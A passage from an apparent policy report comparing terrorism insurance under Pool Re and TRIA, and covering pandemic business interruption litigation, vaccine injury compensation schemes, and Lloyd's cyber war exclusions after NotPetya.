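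The Treasury would lend Pool Re whatever it needed above the £13.1 billion, with no equivalent of TRIA's $100 billion cap. Pool Re pays an annual premium for this guarantee. It has paid £2.37 billion since 2001, an average of about £95 million a year. At that rate, the premiums would cover a £9.5 billion loan once a century, even if Pool Re never repaid it.

Pool Re counts these past premiums in the £13.1 billion that protects taxpayers, because the Treasury would credit them to the scheme if it needed more money. But Pool Re has already paid them to the Treasury, so an attack would start to cost the government money once losses reached about £10.7 billion, not £13.1 billion. The lower figure is still far above anything the scheme has paid.

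Since 1993 Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 certified attacks, most of it for IRA bombs in the 1990s. It has never used the Treasury's guarantee. Between 2016 and 2025 its members received £597 million in dividends, nearly as much as it has ever paid in claims. These dividends are only weak evidence that premiums have been too high, because Pool Re reinsures £2.3 trillion of property and business income, and a quiet period is a poor guide to how often very large attacks happen.

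The British Treasury, like the US Treasury, decides what counts as terrorism, but Pool Re's scheme has no equivalent of the $5 million minimum that excludes small incidents from the US program. On March 23, 2026, arsonists set fire to three ambulances at the Machzike Hadath Synagogue in North London and damaged the building, and the Treasury certified the incident as terrorism. The losses were presumably far too small to draw on Pool Re's fund, but certification can determine whether the victims' own insurers pay. Jonathan Gray, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, warned that a business without terrorism cover might receive nothing after a certified attack.

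### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Until April 2025, members passed risks to Pool Re policy by policy. Pool Re now sells each member one contract for its whole portfolio. The member bears the year's losses up to an agreed amount, called a retention, and Pool Re covers losses above it. Each member has one retention for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and another for all other terrorism.

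The new contracts let members keep more of their own risk, and they have done so. Their combined retentions nearly doubled, from £275 million before the reform to £452 million in April 2025 and £536 million in April 2026. Members together still bear only the first few hundred million pounds of losses, whereas a single insurer in the United States with $5 billion of premiums has a deductible of $1 billion.

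Pool Re has also passed more risk to outside reinsurers. Its private reinsurance has grown from £2.4 billion, according to Pool Re's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024), to £2.75 billion. The latest contract lasts 36 months and is shared among 65 international reinsurers, according to Artemis' *Pool Re completes renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement*. The price fell by 14% after adjusting for the amount of risk, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Pool Re's retro overhaul pays off with 14% rate cut* (2026). In April 2026 Pool Re issued another £100 million catastrophe bond, which brought the total from bonds to £200 million.

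Reinsurers are competing to cover terrorism risk, three decades after they refused it. Their losses are capped, and more than £6 billion of Pool Re's own money and an unlimited state guarantee would cover losses above the cap. Their return to the market therefore does not show that they would cover a British terrorist attack without limit.

The reforms have so far done less for small businesses, about 95% of which have no terrorism insurance. Their standard policies leave it out, and many owners do not realise this. Since April 2026 Pool Re has offered members a discount for including terrorism cover in these policies at little or no extra cost. No insurer had yet made terrorism cover standard across all its commercial property policies when Gray gave an interview for the annual report.

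If many insurers include terrorism cover in every policy, both adverse selection and the number of uninsured shops should fall. At present, a business in central London has much more reason to buy the cover than one in a quiet town. The change would bring in low-risk customers and let insurers collect a smaller charge from more people.

To help prevent attacks, Pool Re has invested 1.7% of its fund in venture capital for security technology, and a specialist division helps insurers and their customers assess threats. The strongest new requirement, however, is a 2025 act of Parliament that will oblige many public venues to prepare for an attack. It is known as Martyn's Law, after a victim of the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Gray expects that underwriters might use a venue's compliance in setting terms, although the security industry would first have to develop a recognised rating. For now,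 the law will probably influence venues more than their insurance premiums do.

### The two designs compared

Pool Re's accumulated fund makes its payments more certain, but it took more than thirty years of premiums to build. If a large attack came in a new scheme's first year, the scheme would have little saved, so it would depend on the state's guarantee from the start. TRIA could offer tens of billions of dollars of federal support as soon as it became law, because it relied on the government's ability to borrow and on insurers' existing capital. However, neither insurers nor their customers pay in advance for the federal layer, and nobody has tested how well the Treasury could collect surcharges after a disaster.

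| | United States (TRIA) | Britain (Pool Re) |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Each insurer, up to 20% of its previous year's premiums | Member insurers, up to £536 million in total since April 2026 |
| Who pays beforehand | Nobody pays the Treasury; customers who choose terrorism cover pay their insurers | Customers pay insurers, insurers pay Pool Re, and Pool Re pays the Treasury |
| What triggers payment | Treasury certification and more than $200 million of industry losses in a year | Treasury certification and losses above a member's retention |
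| What the state provides | 80% of losses above the deductible, until total insured losses reach $100 billion a year | An unlimited loan after £13.1 billion of other funds |
| Who pays afterwards | Commercial policyholders through surcharges, and taxpayers after the largest attacks | Pool Re repays the loan, largely from future premiums |
| What has been paid | Nothing | £634 million by Pool Re for 13 attacks, and nothing under the Treasury guarantee |

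## Pandemic exclusions and state indemnity for vaccine makers

An insurer can limit its losses from terrorism by selling fewer policies in any one district, but this does not work for a pandemic. A hurricane closes businesses in one region, whereas COVID-19 closed restaurants, theatres, gyms and dental practices on several continents within weeks. An insurer that had spread its policies across many countries and trades still faced claims from most of them at once.

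Reinsurance helps little in a pandemic because no region is safe enough to send capital to the others, as the Congressional Research Service's *Insurance and Unexpected Risks* (2020) points out.

*Pandemic Risk* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, adds that pandemic losses are very hard to predict because they depend on how a new pathogen spreads and on how customers and governments react. Some analysts also doubt that a lockdown counts as an accident, since officials choose to impose it.

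Buyers were also scarce. In 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re, the broker Marsh and the modelling firm Metabiota offered PathogenRX, which covered income lost to an outbreak without requiring property damage, but they sold only one policy.

### From SARS to the standard exclusion

SARS, a coronavirus that emerged in China in 2002, killed fewer than 1,000 people but emptied hotels across East Asia. Insurers in Hong Kong paid record claims and then stopped covering business interruption from contagious disease, according to the South China Morning Post's *Insurers may not cover business losses related to Hong Kong's shutdown orders*.

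US insurers acted before suffering a comparable loss. In 2006 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced an exclusion for loss caused by any virus or bacterium that can make people ill. The Congressional Research Service's *Business Interruption Insurance and COVID-19* (2021) notes that the exclusion applies to property damage, lost income and government-ordered closures. Claims Journal (2006) reported that a second drafting body filed a similar clause that November with avian flu in mind.

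By the end of 2019, about 83% of US business interruption policies excluded viruses, and 98% paid only if the business had suffered physical loss. Only 30% to 40% of small businesses had this kind of insurance. Policyholders filed about 210,000 pandemic claims between January and November 2020. Insurers had paid about 3,600 of them by then, for a total of $420 million.

Insurers paid customers who had explicitly bought cover for disease. Before 2020, event organisers could usually add it to a cancellation policy for an extra charge. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs US college sports, collected $270 million after cancelling its 2020 championships, including a basketball tournament it had expected to bring in more than $800 million. Insurers then withdrew this option or raised its price, and in 2022 the association formed a captive insurer to cover its own risks.

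### What the courts decided

Many British policies covered disease without requiring property damage, but insurers disputed what the policies meant. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, brought a test case on behalf of policyholders. The UK Supreme Court considered 28 clauses from 21 policies in *Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd v Financial Conduct Authority and others* (2021). The ruling directly affected 370,000 policyholders, according to the insurance lawyer Samantha Holland.

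A typical clause covered business interruption caused by a disease occurring within 25 miles of the premises. Insurers argued that the national lockdown would have closed a restaurant even if nobody within 25 miles had been ill, so local cases had not caused its loss. The Supreme Court held that a single local case was enough, because the government had acted in response to all the cases in the country and each was an equal cause of the lockdown. On the insurers' reading, the clause would have lost nearly all its value once an outbreak became large. The court dismissed all the insurers' appeals and allowed the FCA's four appeals, two of them with qualifications, according to HSF Kramer's *Supreme Court ruling on business interruption insurance* (2021).

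Most US cases depended on whether a closed business had suffered "direct physical loss or damage". Another Planet Entertainment, a concert promoter in California, said that it had lost more than $20 million and that droplets carrying the virus had physically altered its venues. Its policy had no virus exclusion. In a brief supporting the promoter, California Pizza Kitchen (2023) argued that the insurer could have attached the standard exclusion and had chosen not to.

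The California Supreme Court ruled for the insurer in a dispute over a concert promoter's pandemic losses. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero (2024), in *Another Planet Entertainment, LLC v. Vigilant Insurance Company*, wrote that physical loss requires a "distinct, demonstrable, physical alteration" that injures the property itself. The virus endangered people but did not alter the seats or walls, and the closure orders were legal restrictions rather than physical changes. A lasting contaminant that made a building unusable might qualify, but the promoter had not shown that the virus was one. The policy also measured lost income over the time needed to repair or replace property, and no property needed either.

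By October 2023, federal appeals courts had sided with insurers in every COVID-19 business interruption case they had decided. Only two state supreme courts, Vermont's and North Carolina's, have favoured policyholders, according to McGuireWoods' *North Carolina Supreme Court Unlocks the Door to COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage* (2024). The North Carolina judges reasoned that because the insurer had not defined "direct physical loss", restaurant owners could reasonably take it to include losing the use of their dining rooms. On the same day, they ruled against a clothing chain whose policy excluded contamination. Robinson Cole's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025) predicts that the restaurants' victory will cost insurers little, because the deadlines for new lawsuits have passed and many policies exclude viruses.

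The British and American results differ mainly because British insurers had sold clauses that specifically named disease, whereas most American policyholders were claiming virus losses under insurance designed for fires and storms.

### Monthly losses and insurers' capital

In 2020 and 2021, legislators in 16 states and Puerto Rico introduced bills to make insurers pay for COVID-19 losses under existing policies, in some cases by cancelling the virus exclusions, but none passed. Insurers argued that such laws would bankrupt them. Their trade association estimated the closure losses of businesses with fewer than 500 employees at $393 billion to $668 billion a month, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Property Casualty Trade Group Updates Business Interruption Analysis*. US property and casualty insurers had $847.8 billion of capital at the end of 2019 to back all their policies, enough to cover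 five to nine weeks of such losses.

The association was lobbying against the bills, and its figures appear to include businesses that had no business interruption insurance. Even if only 40% of the losses were insured, insurers would have owed $157 billion to $267 billion a month. Their capital would have lasted three to five months, so they could not have paid for a year of closures. The rating agency AM Best similarly calculated that two months of compulsory payments could use up half of insurers' capital, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Two Months of Retroactive Business Interruption Coverage*.

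### The backstops proposed in 2020

Several plans for the next pandemic would have left nearly all the risk with the government.

| Proposal | Insurers' share | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Risk Insurance Act | A deductible of 5% of premiums, then 5% of further losses | 95% above the deductible, until insured losses reach $750 billion a year |
| Chubb's plan for businesses with up to 500 employees | $15 billion, rising to $30 billion | $735 billion at first |
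| Chubb's plan for larger businesses | $15 billion, rising to $30 billion | $385 billion at first |
| Insurance associations' plan | None | All losses covered |
| Lloyd's "Black Swan Re" | A pool of insurers' capital | A guarantee once the pool runs out |

Representative Carolyn Maloney modelled the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act on TRIA but made it much more generous to insurers. An insurer with $2 billion of premiums and $1 billion of claims would bear $520 million of those claims under TRIA, but would have borne $145 million under her bill. The government would not have recovered its payments through surcharges. Insurers could also have chosen not to participate, whereas TRIA requires them to offer terrorism cover.

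In its *Pandemic Business Interruption Program* (2020), the US insurer Chubb proposed that if the government declared a pandemic and ordered a lockdown, small businesses would soon receive a fixed sum based on up to three months of payroll. They would have paid only for the insurers' share of the risk, and Chubb expected about 90% to join because they would be enrolled unless they opted out. The plan's two parts would together have provided up to $1.15 trillion, with insurers at first supplying $30 billion, or 2.6%.

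The Lloyd's paper *Supporting global recovery and resilience for customers and economies* also described Recover Re, which would have paid businesses immediately for COVID-19 losses and collected premiums over the next 10 to 20 years. For losses that had already happened, this would have worked more like a loan than insurance.

Congress enacted none of the American plans, and Maloney's bill failed again after she reintroduced it in November 2021. Several things worked against them. Insurers could take so little of the risk that their main contribution would have been handling claims, and they warned that millions of claims at once might overwhelm them. Premiums that reflected the risk would have been unaffordable without large subsidies. Restaurants with thin margins might not have bought even cheap cover, especially after seeing the government help uninsured businesses. There was also less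 pressure to act than there had been before TRIA. Lenders in 2002 expected more attacks and wanted the buildings they financed insured, but many people in 2020 could regard COVID-19 as a once-in-a-century event.

A British proposal, also called Pandemic Re, made little progress. Insurance Age's *Pandemic Re* found that the Treasury had met its organisers only three times, for a total of two hours. Britain did create narrower schemes for trade credit and for film and television production.

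The United States relied on relief after the event. Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for the pandemic response, including about $1.2 trillion in loans and grants to small businesses. The largest programme, the Paycheck Protection Program, lent $792 billion that borrowers did not have to repay if they met its conditions. The money reached millions of businesses quickly, but officials estimated that $36 billion of the small-business aid was paid improperly, some of it because of fraud. Businesses now have reason to expect similar help next time.

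### Life insurers and the same pandemic

Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well, which Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, attributes to their preparation. They had used records of past epidemics to model extra deaths, and European solvency rules required them to hold capital for a pandemic. Property and cyber insurers had not seen how exposed they were. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, says that property insurers took heavy losses on business interruption. That description fits Britain better than the US, where the $420 million that insurers had paid by November 2020 suggests that their exclusions mostly held.

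Life insurers probably coped for other reasons besides modelling. Deaths in the United States rose by nearly a fifth in 2020, so life insurers had a worse year than usual, but a business interruption insurer without exclusions would have gone from a few claims to claims from most of its customers. COVID-19 also killed mainly older people, who tend to have less life insurance. Life insurers would have found it harder to cope if the same number of deaths had been among people of working age.

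### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

Insurers have also refused to cover companies that make vaccines. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, and President Ford soon proposed vaccinating the whole country. The manufacturers' insurers announced they would exclude the vaccine from liability policies.

Insurers mainly feared lawsuits, rather than that the vaccine was dangerous. When doctors vaccinate tens of millions of people, some will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, and many of them may sue. Even unfounded lawsuits cost money to defend. A federal appeals court had also recently upheld a verdict against a polio vaccine maker for failing to warn a child's parents of the risk. One product given to most of the population could therefore produce thousands of related claims, each small enough to insure on its own.

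The manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without protection. In August Congress made the federal government the only defendant for injuries from the programme, although the government could recover money from negligent manufacturers. Vaccination began in October, but the feared epidemic never came, and vaccination stopped in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine appears to have caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

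More than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Over 4,000 filed claims, seeking more than $3 billion in total, and the government eventually paid about $90 million. That is roughly $2 per person vaccinated, which a small charge on each dose could have covered. But an insurer would have had to set its price before the first injection, and in the summer of 1976 nobody knew how much the claims would cost.

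### A fund for childhood vaccines

Ten years later the same problem threatened routine childhood vaccines. Parents were suing over brain damage they attributed to the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court said that lawsuits had risen from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

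The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a no-fault fund, so claimants do not have to show that anyone was careless. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, claimants must prove causation. The fund's money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. Claimants must apply to the fund first, but may then reject its decision and sue the manufacturer. *Bruesewitz*, however, ruled out suits claiming that a vaccine's design was defective.

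By 2025 the fund had paid about $5 billion and compensated some 12,000 people. The tax is the same for safer and riskier vaccines, so it gives manufacturers no direct reason to improve safety. The system relies mainly on federal licensing and monitoring for that.

### The PREP Act

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act) gives manufacturers much stronger protection in emergencies. Once the health secretary issues a declaration, people harmed by the vaccines, drugs or devices it covers can sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Otherwise, they can apply to a separate compensation programme, which is much less generous than the 1986 fund.

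| | 1986 fund | PREP Act programme |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on doses | Congressional appropriations |
| Usual deadline for an injury claim | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claimants' legal fees | Usually paid, even if a reasonable claim fails | Not paid |
| Who decides | Judicial officers, with appeals to the courts | Health officials, with no court review |

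COVID-19 vaccines fall under the PREP Act. The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2024 that the Act's compensation programme had received nearly 14,000 claims, almost all about COVID-19. By June 2024, the programme had decided only about a quarter of them and found about 3% of those eligible for compensation. Many illnesses after vaccination are coincidental and some claimants sent no medical records, so the low rate does not prove critics' claim that the programme fails injured people. But without court review, it is difficult to tell how many valid claims officials rejected.

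Congress would have to tax COVID-19 vaccines to move them into the 1986 fund, and it had not done so by the end of 2025. The health department had already extended the PREP Act declaration for COVID-19 to the end of 2029.

Political pressure on both systems has grown since Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. In July 2025 he promised to overhaul the 1986 fund, and Representative Paul Gosar introduced a bill to remove manufacturers' special protection from lawsuits. Kennedy can add injuries to the fund's list by regulation, without a vote in Congress. This would help more claimants, but enough new claims could exhaust the fund, and only Congress can raise the tax that finances it. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced that it would recommend vaccinating all children against 11 diseases, down from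 17. If fewer children are vaccinated as a result, the tax will raise less money.

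## NotPetya and Lloyd's exclusion of state-backed cyberattacks

Malware can cross borders faster than any disease, so insuring customers on several continents protects an insurer no better against malware than against a pandemic. On June 27, 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to at least 64 countries. The attackers had hacked the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses used to send tax data to the government, and hidden the malware in the program's updates. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid did not get their data back.

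Ukraine, the main target, blamed Russia within days. In February 2018, the US and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. The attack cost insurers about $3 billion, mostly under policies they had not priced for cyberattacks. Some insurers refused to pay, arguing that NotPetya was an act of war.

### Merck and Mondelez

NotPetya reached the American drug maker Merck through a server in its Ukrainian office. It infected about 10,000 of the company's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, disrupting manufacturing, research and sales. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion under its property insurance, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders Focus Turns to Insurers* (2023).

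*Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the appeal ruling by the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, describes Merck's coverage as 26 all-risk policies in three layers, with limits of $1.75 billion above a retention of $150 million. This was enough to pay the whole claim above the retention. The policies also defined physical damage to include corrupted data, so Merck avoided the problem of proving physical damage that defeated most American businesses claiming for COVID-19.

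The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. The insurers conceded that NotPetya might not have been "warlike", but argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm.

In December 2021 the trial judge, Thomas Walsh, ruled for Merck. He noted that the insurers knew governments carried out cyberattacks but had kept almost the same wording for years. The appeals court upheld his ruling in May 2023. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the policyholder's favour, and the judges concluded that this exclusion required military action.

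In ruling for Merck, the New Jersey judges discussed an earlier case in which a parachute flare drifted onto a milk-processing plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War and set it on fire. The plant, like Merck, was a bystander, but the court upheld the insurer's refusal to pay because an aircraft had dropped the flare as part of a military operation. The New Jersey judges saw no such operation behind NotPetya, which had struck a civilian software company and its civilian customers.

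The law firm Kennedys argues in *What is Hostile or Warlike?* that Judge Walsh was wrong to limit the exclusion to "traditional" warfare, a concept he did not define, and that he ignored the meaning of "hostile". This criticism has some force, since the exclusion expressly applied in peacetime. But the insurers' reading had no clear limit, because governments show ill will in many ways that nobody would call war.

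Neither court decided whether Russia was responsible, and the appeals court declined to define which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. The food company Mondelez had brought a similar claim for more than $100 million against Zurich American, which relied on an exclusion with the same wording. The two companies settled in October 2022, during the trial. Neither settlement's terms are public.

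### What Lloyd's required in 2022

Lloyd's of London is a market in which separately funded syndicates sell insurance under central supervision. In 2020, Lloyd's required every policy to state whether it covered cyber losses, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions*. The requirement was meant to end silent coverage in property and liability policies, but specialised cyber policies could still cover attacks by states.

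The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the firms that manage the syndicates, announced four model exclusions for these policies on November 25, 2021, in Davison's *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses* (2021). Judge Walsh's ruling came 11 days later, so it cannot have prompted them. The standard war exclusion they were meant to replace dated from 1938, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration*.

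In Market Bulletin Y5381, issued on August 16, 2022, Lloyd's required standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from March 31, 2023 to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks. Lloyd's was worried about accumulation risk. Harmful code spreads easily and societies depend on computer systems, so one attack could cost far more than insurers could pay.

The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts the combined limits of US cyber policies at $1.9 trillion and annual premiums at about $9.1 billion. An attack that used up 1% of those limits would cost insurers $19 billion, about two years of premiums.

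The bulletin set five minimum requirements, which Lloyd's explained to a US Treasury advisory committee in its *FACI Presentation* (2022).

1. The policy must exclude losses from war, whether or not anyone has declared it, unless a separate clause already does so.
2. It must exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. It may still cover less damaging attacks by states.
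3. It must make clear whether it excludes computers outside the impaired state. Lloyd's left this choice to insurers and their customers.
4. It must set out a robust basis for attributing an attack to a state.
5. It must define its key terms clearly.

An insurer could ask for an exemption from the rule. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) notes that the rule could leave Lloyd's policies covering less than those sold elsewhere, although Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported it.

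### What the four model clauses leave covered

The LMA replaced its four clauses in January 2023. *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023) explains that each now has an "A" version that meets the requirements of Y5381 and a "B" version that omits attribution and needs Lloyd's agreement. All the clauses exclude war and any state-backed cyberattack that is part of a war, but they differ in how they treat other state-backed attacks.

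| Clause | State-backed attacks outside war that remain covered |
|---|---|
| LMA 5564 | None |
| LMA 5565 | Attacks that do not seriously harm a state, up to a special limit |
| LMA 5566 | Attacks that do not seriously harm a state, up to the full policy limit |
| LMA 5567 | The same as LMA 5566, plus losses on computers outside a seriously harmed state |

Suppose a foreign government's hackers encrypt one company's files and cause $20 million of damage, and the company has a $50 million cyber policy. Under the original LMA 5564, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2021), the insurer pays nothing. The original LMA 5565, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* (2021), has a blank space for a special limit. If the insurer has written in $5 million, it pays $5 million, and if it has left the space blank, it pays nothing. Under LMA 5566 or LMA 5567, it pays the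 full $20 million, less any retention. If ordinary criminals had carried out the same attack, none of the four clauses would apply.

The original version of LMA 5566, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* (2021), also excluded retaliatory cyberattacks between any of China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. This exclusion applied no matter how little damage the attacks caused. The LMA dropped it from the revised clause, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* (2023).

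Each clause except LMA 5564 depends on whether an attack makes a country an "impacted state". A country qualifies if the attack has had a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities. The clauses give no figure for how many people must lose the service or for how long.

This threshold would have been hard to apply to the WannaCry attack of May 2017. Britain and the United States later blamed North Korea for the attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led the health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Health care is an essential service under the clauses, but most of the country carried on as usual. An insurer and a British policyholder could disagree in good faith about whether the attack met the threshold.

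A company that provides an essential service could lose its cover even if it is the only target of a state's attack. For example, an attack on the operator of a national payment system might do enough damage to make the country an impacted state, which could trigger the exclusion. Some insurers have fixed this with wordings under which an attack on the policyholder alone does not trigger the exclusion. The LMA's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists several approved wordings of this kind.

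### Seven classes of wording

Insurers and brokers wrote their own versions of the exclusion, so Lloyd's sorted them into classes. Turk's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Market Bulletin Y5433, 2024) sets out the classes and which of them syndicates may use.

| Type | Wording | Status in new insurance policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excludes all state-backed cyberattacks | Allowed |
| 2 | Excludes attacks that are part of a war, and all losses from other attacks that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
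| 3 | As Type 2, but covers losses outside the impaired state if the attack is not part of a war | Allowed |
| 4 | As Type 3, but also covers wartime attacks outside the warring states | Not allowed since January 2025 |
| 5 | Close to Type 2 or 3, but replaces the impairment threshold with a state's use of force in response and a broad infrastructure test | Allowed |
| 6 | Does not comply, but has a temporary exemption | Allowed until the exemption expires |
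| 7 | Does not comply, or there is no exclusion | Not allowed since July 2024 |

LMA 5564 is Type 1, LMA 5565 and 5566 are Type 2, and LMA 5567 is Type 3. Most of the wordings on the LMA's list are Type 3, and Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) reported that LMA 5567A was the most popular of the revised clauses. Customers evidently value protection against attacks aimed at countries other than their own.

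They lose that protection if the attack is part of a war. About an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Germany was not at war, but a turbine operator insured under the revised LMA 5567 could not have claimed, because the clause also excludes attacks made in immediate preparation for a war. A Type 4 policy would have covered it. Syndicates may still sell such cover, but only as a clear and separate grant, for example in its own policy, so that the insurer must deliberately choose to offer it.

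### NotPetya under the new clauses

The new clauses would not have changed Merck's lawsuit directly, because they apply to cyber policies and Merck claimed under property policies. If a company like Merck had held a cyber policy with one of the revised clauses, and its insurer could prove that Russia was responsible, coverage would depend on how badly the attack harmed Ukraine and whether it was part of a war.

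| Clause | Ukraine not seriously harmed | Ukraine seriously harmed, but not as part of a war | Attack was part of a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMA 5564 | Nothing covered | Nothing covered | Nothing covered |
| LMA 5565 | Covered up to the special limit | Nothing covered | Nothing covered |
| LMA 5566 | Covered | Nothing covered | Nothing covered |
| LMA 5567 | Covered | Computers outside Ukraine covered | Nothing covered |

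The outcome in the first column is unlikely because NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks, government ministries, power companies and hospitals on the same day, which would have given an insurer a strong case that Ukraine was an impacted state. Under LMA 5565 and 5566, a company would then have lost its cover for computers in New Jersey because of what the same malware had done in Kyiv. The revised LMA 5567, in the version without attribution published as *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), would have preserved most of a claim like Merck's, excluding only the losses on computers in Ukraine.

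It is harder to say whether NotPetya was part of a war. Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, and the clause's definition of war includes rebellions and civil wars. In 2018 the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya and described it as part of a continuing effort to destabilise Ukraine. But nobody has shown that the attack supported a particular military operation, and the New Jersey appeals judges placed it "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". The insurer would have had to prove the connection and might well have failed. Even under the most generous of the four clauses, a company with more than $1 billion at stake could have faced another long lawsuit.

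LMA 5567 also gives less protection as an attack gets worse. If NotPetya had shut down hospitals and banks across Germany and the United States, those countries would have become impacted states too, and policyholders would have lost cover for computers there. The UK Supreme Court refused to read disease clauses in a way that would have made them nearly worthless in a large outbreak, but the wording of LMA 5567 does have that effect in a large attack. This limits the insurer's accumulation risk, but it also means customers cannot rely on the policy in the largest attacks.

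### Who decides that a state was responsible?

Like the other 2021 clauses, the original LMA 5567, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021), relied mainly on whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located blamed another state. Until that government did, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and did not have to pay. If the government took unreasonably long or reached no conclusion, the insurer had to prove responsibility with other evidence.

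For NotPetya, this rule would have produced different results in different countries. Ukraine's government blamed Russia within a week. The US government took nearly eight months, and an American company could have gone unpaid during that time while its factories recovered. The malware also infected Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, but the Russian government was unlikely to attribute the attack to itself.

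DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that otherwise welcomed the clauses, warned that a government might, for political reasons, avoid blaming another state, and that secrecy could prevent insurers from reaching their own view. Dyson (2022) observed after the first ruling in the Merck litigation that the case provided no guidance either.

In 2023 the LMA changed the rule so that the insurer and the policyholder consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence is available, which may include a government's statement. The clauses also no longer let the insurer withhold payment while attribution is pending. This is fairer to policyholders, but only a court has the final say. An intelligence agency may also hold the best evidence and refuse to release it. Because the insurer has the burden of proof, it may have to pay for an attack that everyone privately believes a state carried out.

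An insurer could also have to pay claims that its reinsurer won't cover. If a court finds the evidence against a state too weak, the insurer must pay its customers. Its reinsurer might then persuade a different court or an arbitrator that the same evidence is sufficient, and refuse to pay the insurer. When announcing the original clauses, Davison advised underwriters to consider the wording of their reinsurance before choosing a clause.

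### Objections to the exclusion

Lawyers for policyholders saw the bulletin as an attempt to broaden the war exclusion (Anderson Kill, *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions*, 2022). The Australian firm Allens objected in *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) that the model clauses left key terms undefined and would lead to disputes. The 2023 revisions did little to fix this, because they still do not define "major detrimental impact".

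With a sharper threshold, such as a million people losing electricity for 24 hours, both sides could usually tell whether the exclusion applied. But an insurer could then face enormous claims from an attack that stayed just below the threshold, or that harmed a country in a way nobody had thought to list.

A more basic objection is that the exclusion depends on who launched an attack, while accumulation risk depends on how far the damage spreads. If criminals without state backing released malware as destructive as NotPetya, the exclusion would not apply and insurers could owe just as much. Widespread failures can also occur without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the modelling firm CyberCube estimated the insured loss at up to $1.5 billion.

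Lloyd's accepts part of this objection. Turk acknowledges that some systemic losses do not come from states and that many state-backed attacks are not systemic, but argues that a state may attack to disrupt another state's functioning. That is a reasonable basis for treating states differently, since a criminal usually wants victims who can still pay. But the exclusion leaves insurers exposed to mistakes and to criminals who lose control of their malware. Some Type 5 wordings also exclude infrastructure failures, which reduces more of this risk for insurers but leaves customers with less cover, whoever is responsible.

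### Proposals for a government backstop

By 2026 some insurers were openly saying that they could not cover the largest cyber losses. The reinsurer Swiss Re concluded in a study that "extreme cyber accumulation" by definition exceeds what private companies can absorb, as Hinton reported in *Swiss Re* (2026). Swiss Re would benefit if governments took on this risk, but the US exposure figures make its concern plausible.

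The US terrorism insurance programme, TRIA, would help little after a Russian cyberattack on American hospitals, even if the Treasury certified it as terrorism. TRIA reimburses insurers for part of what they owe, and an insurer owes nothing for a loss its policy excludes. For a federal backstop to work, the government would therefore have to persuade or require insurers to restore cover for state-backed attacks, as well as pay part of the claims.

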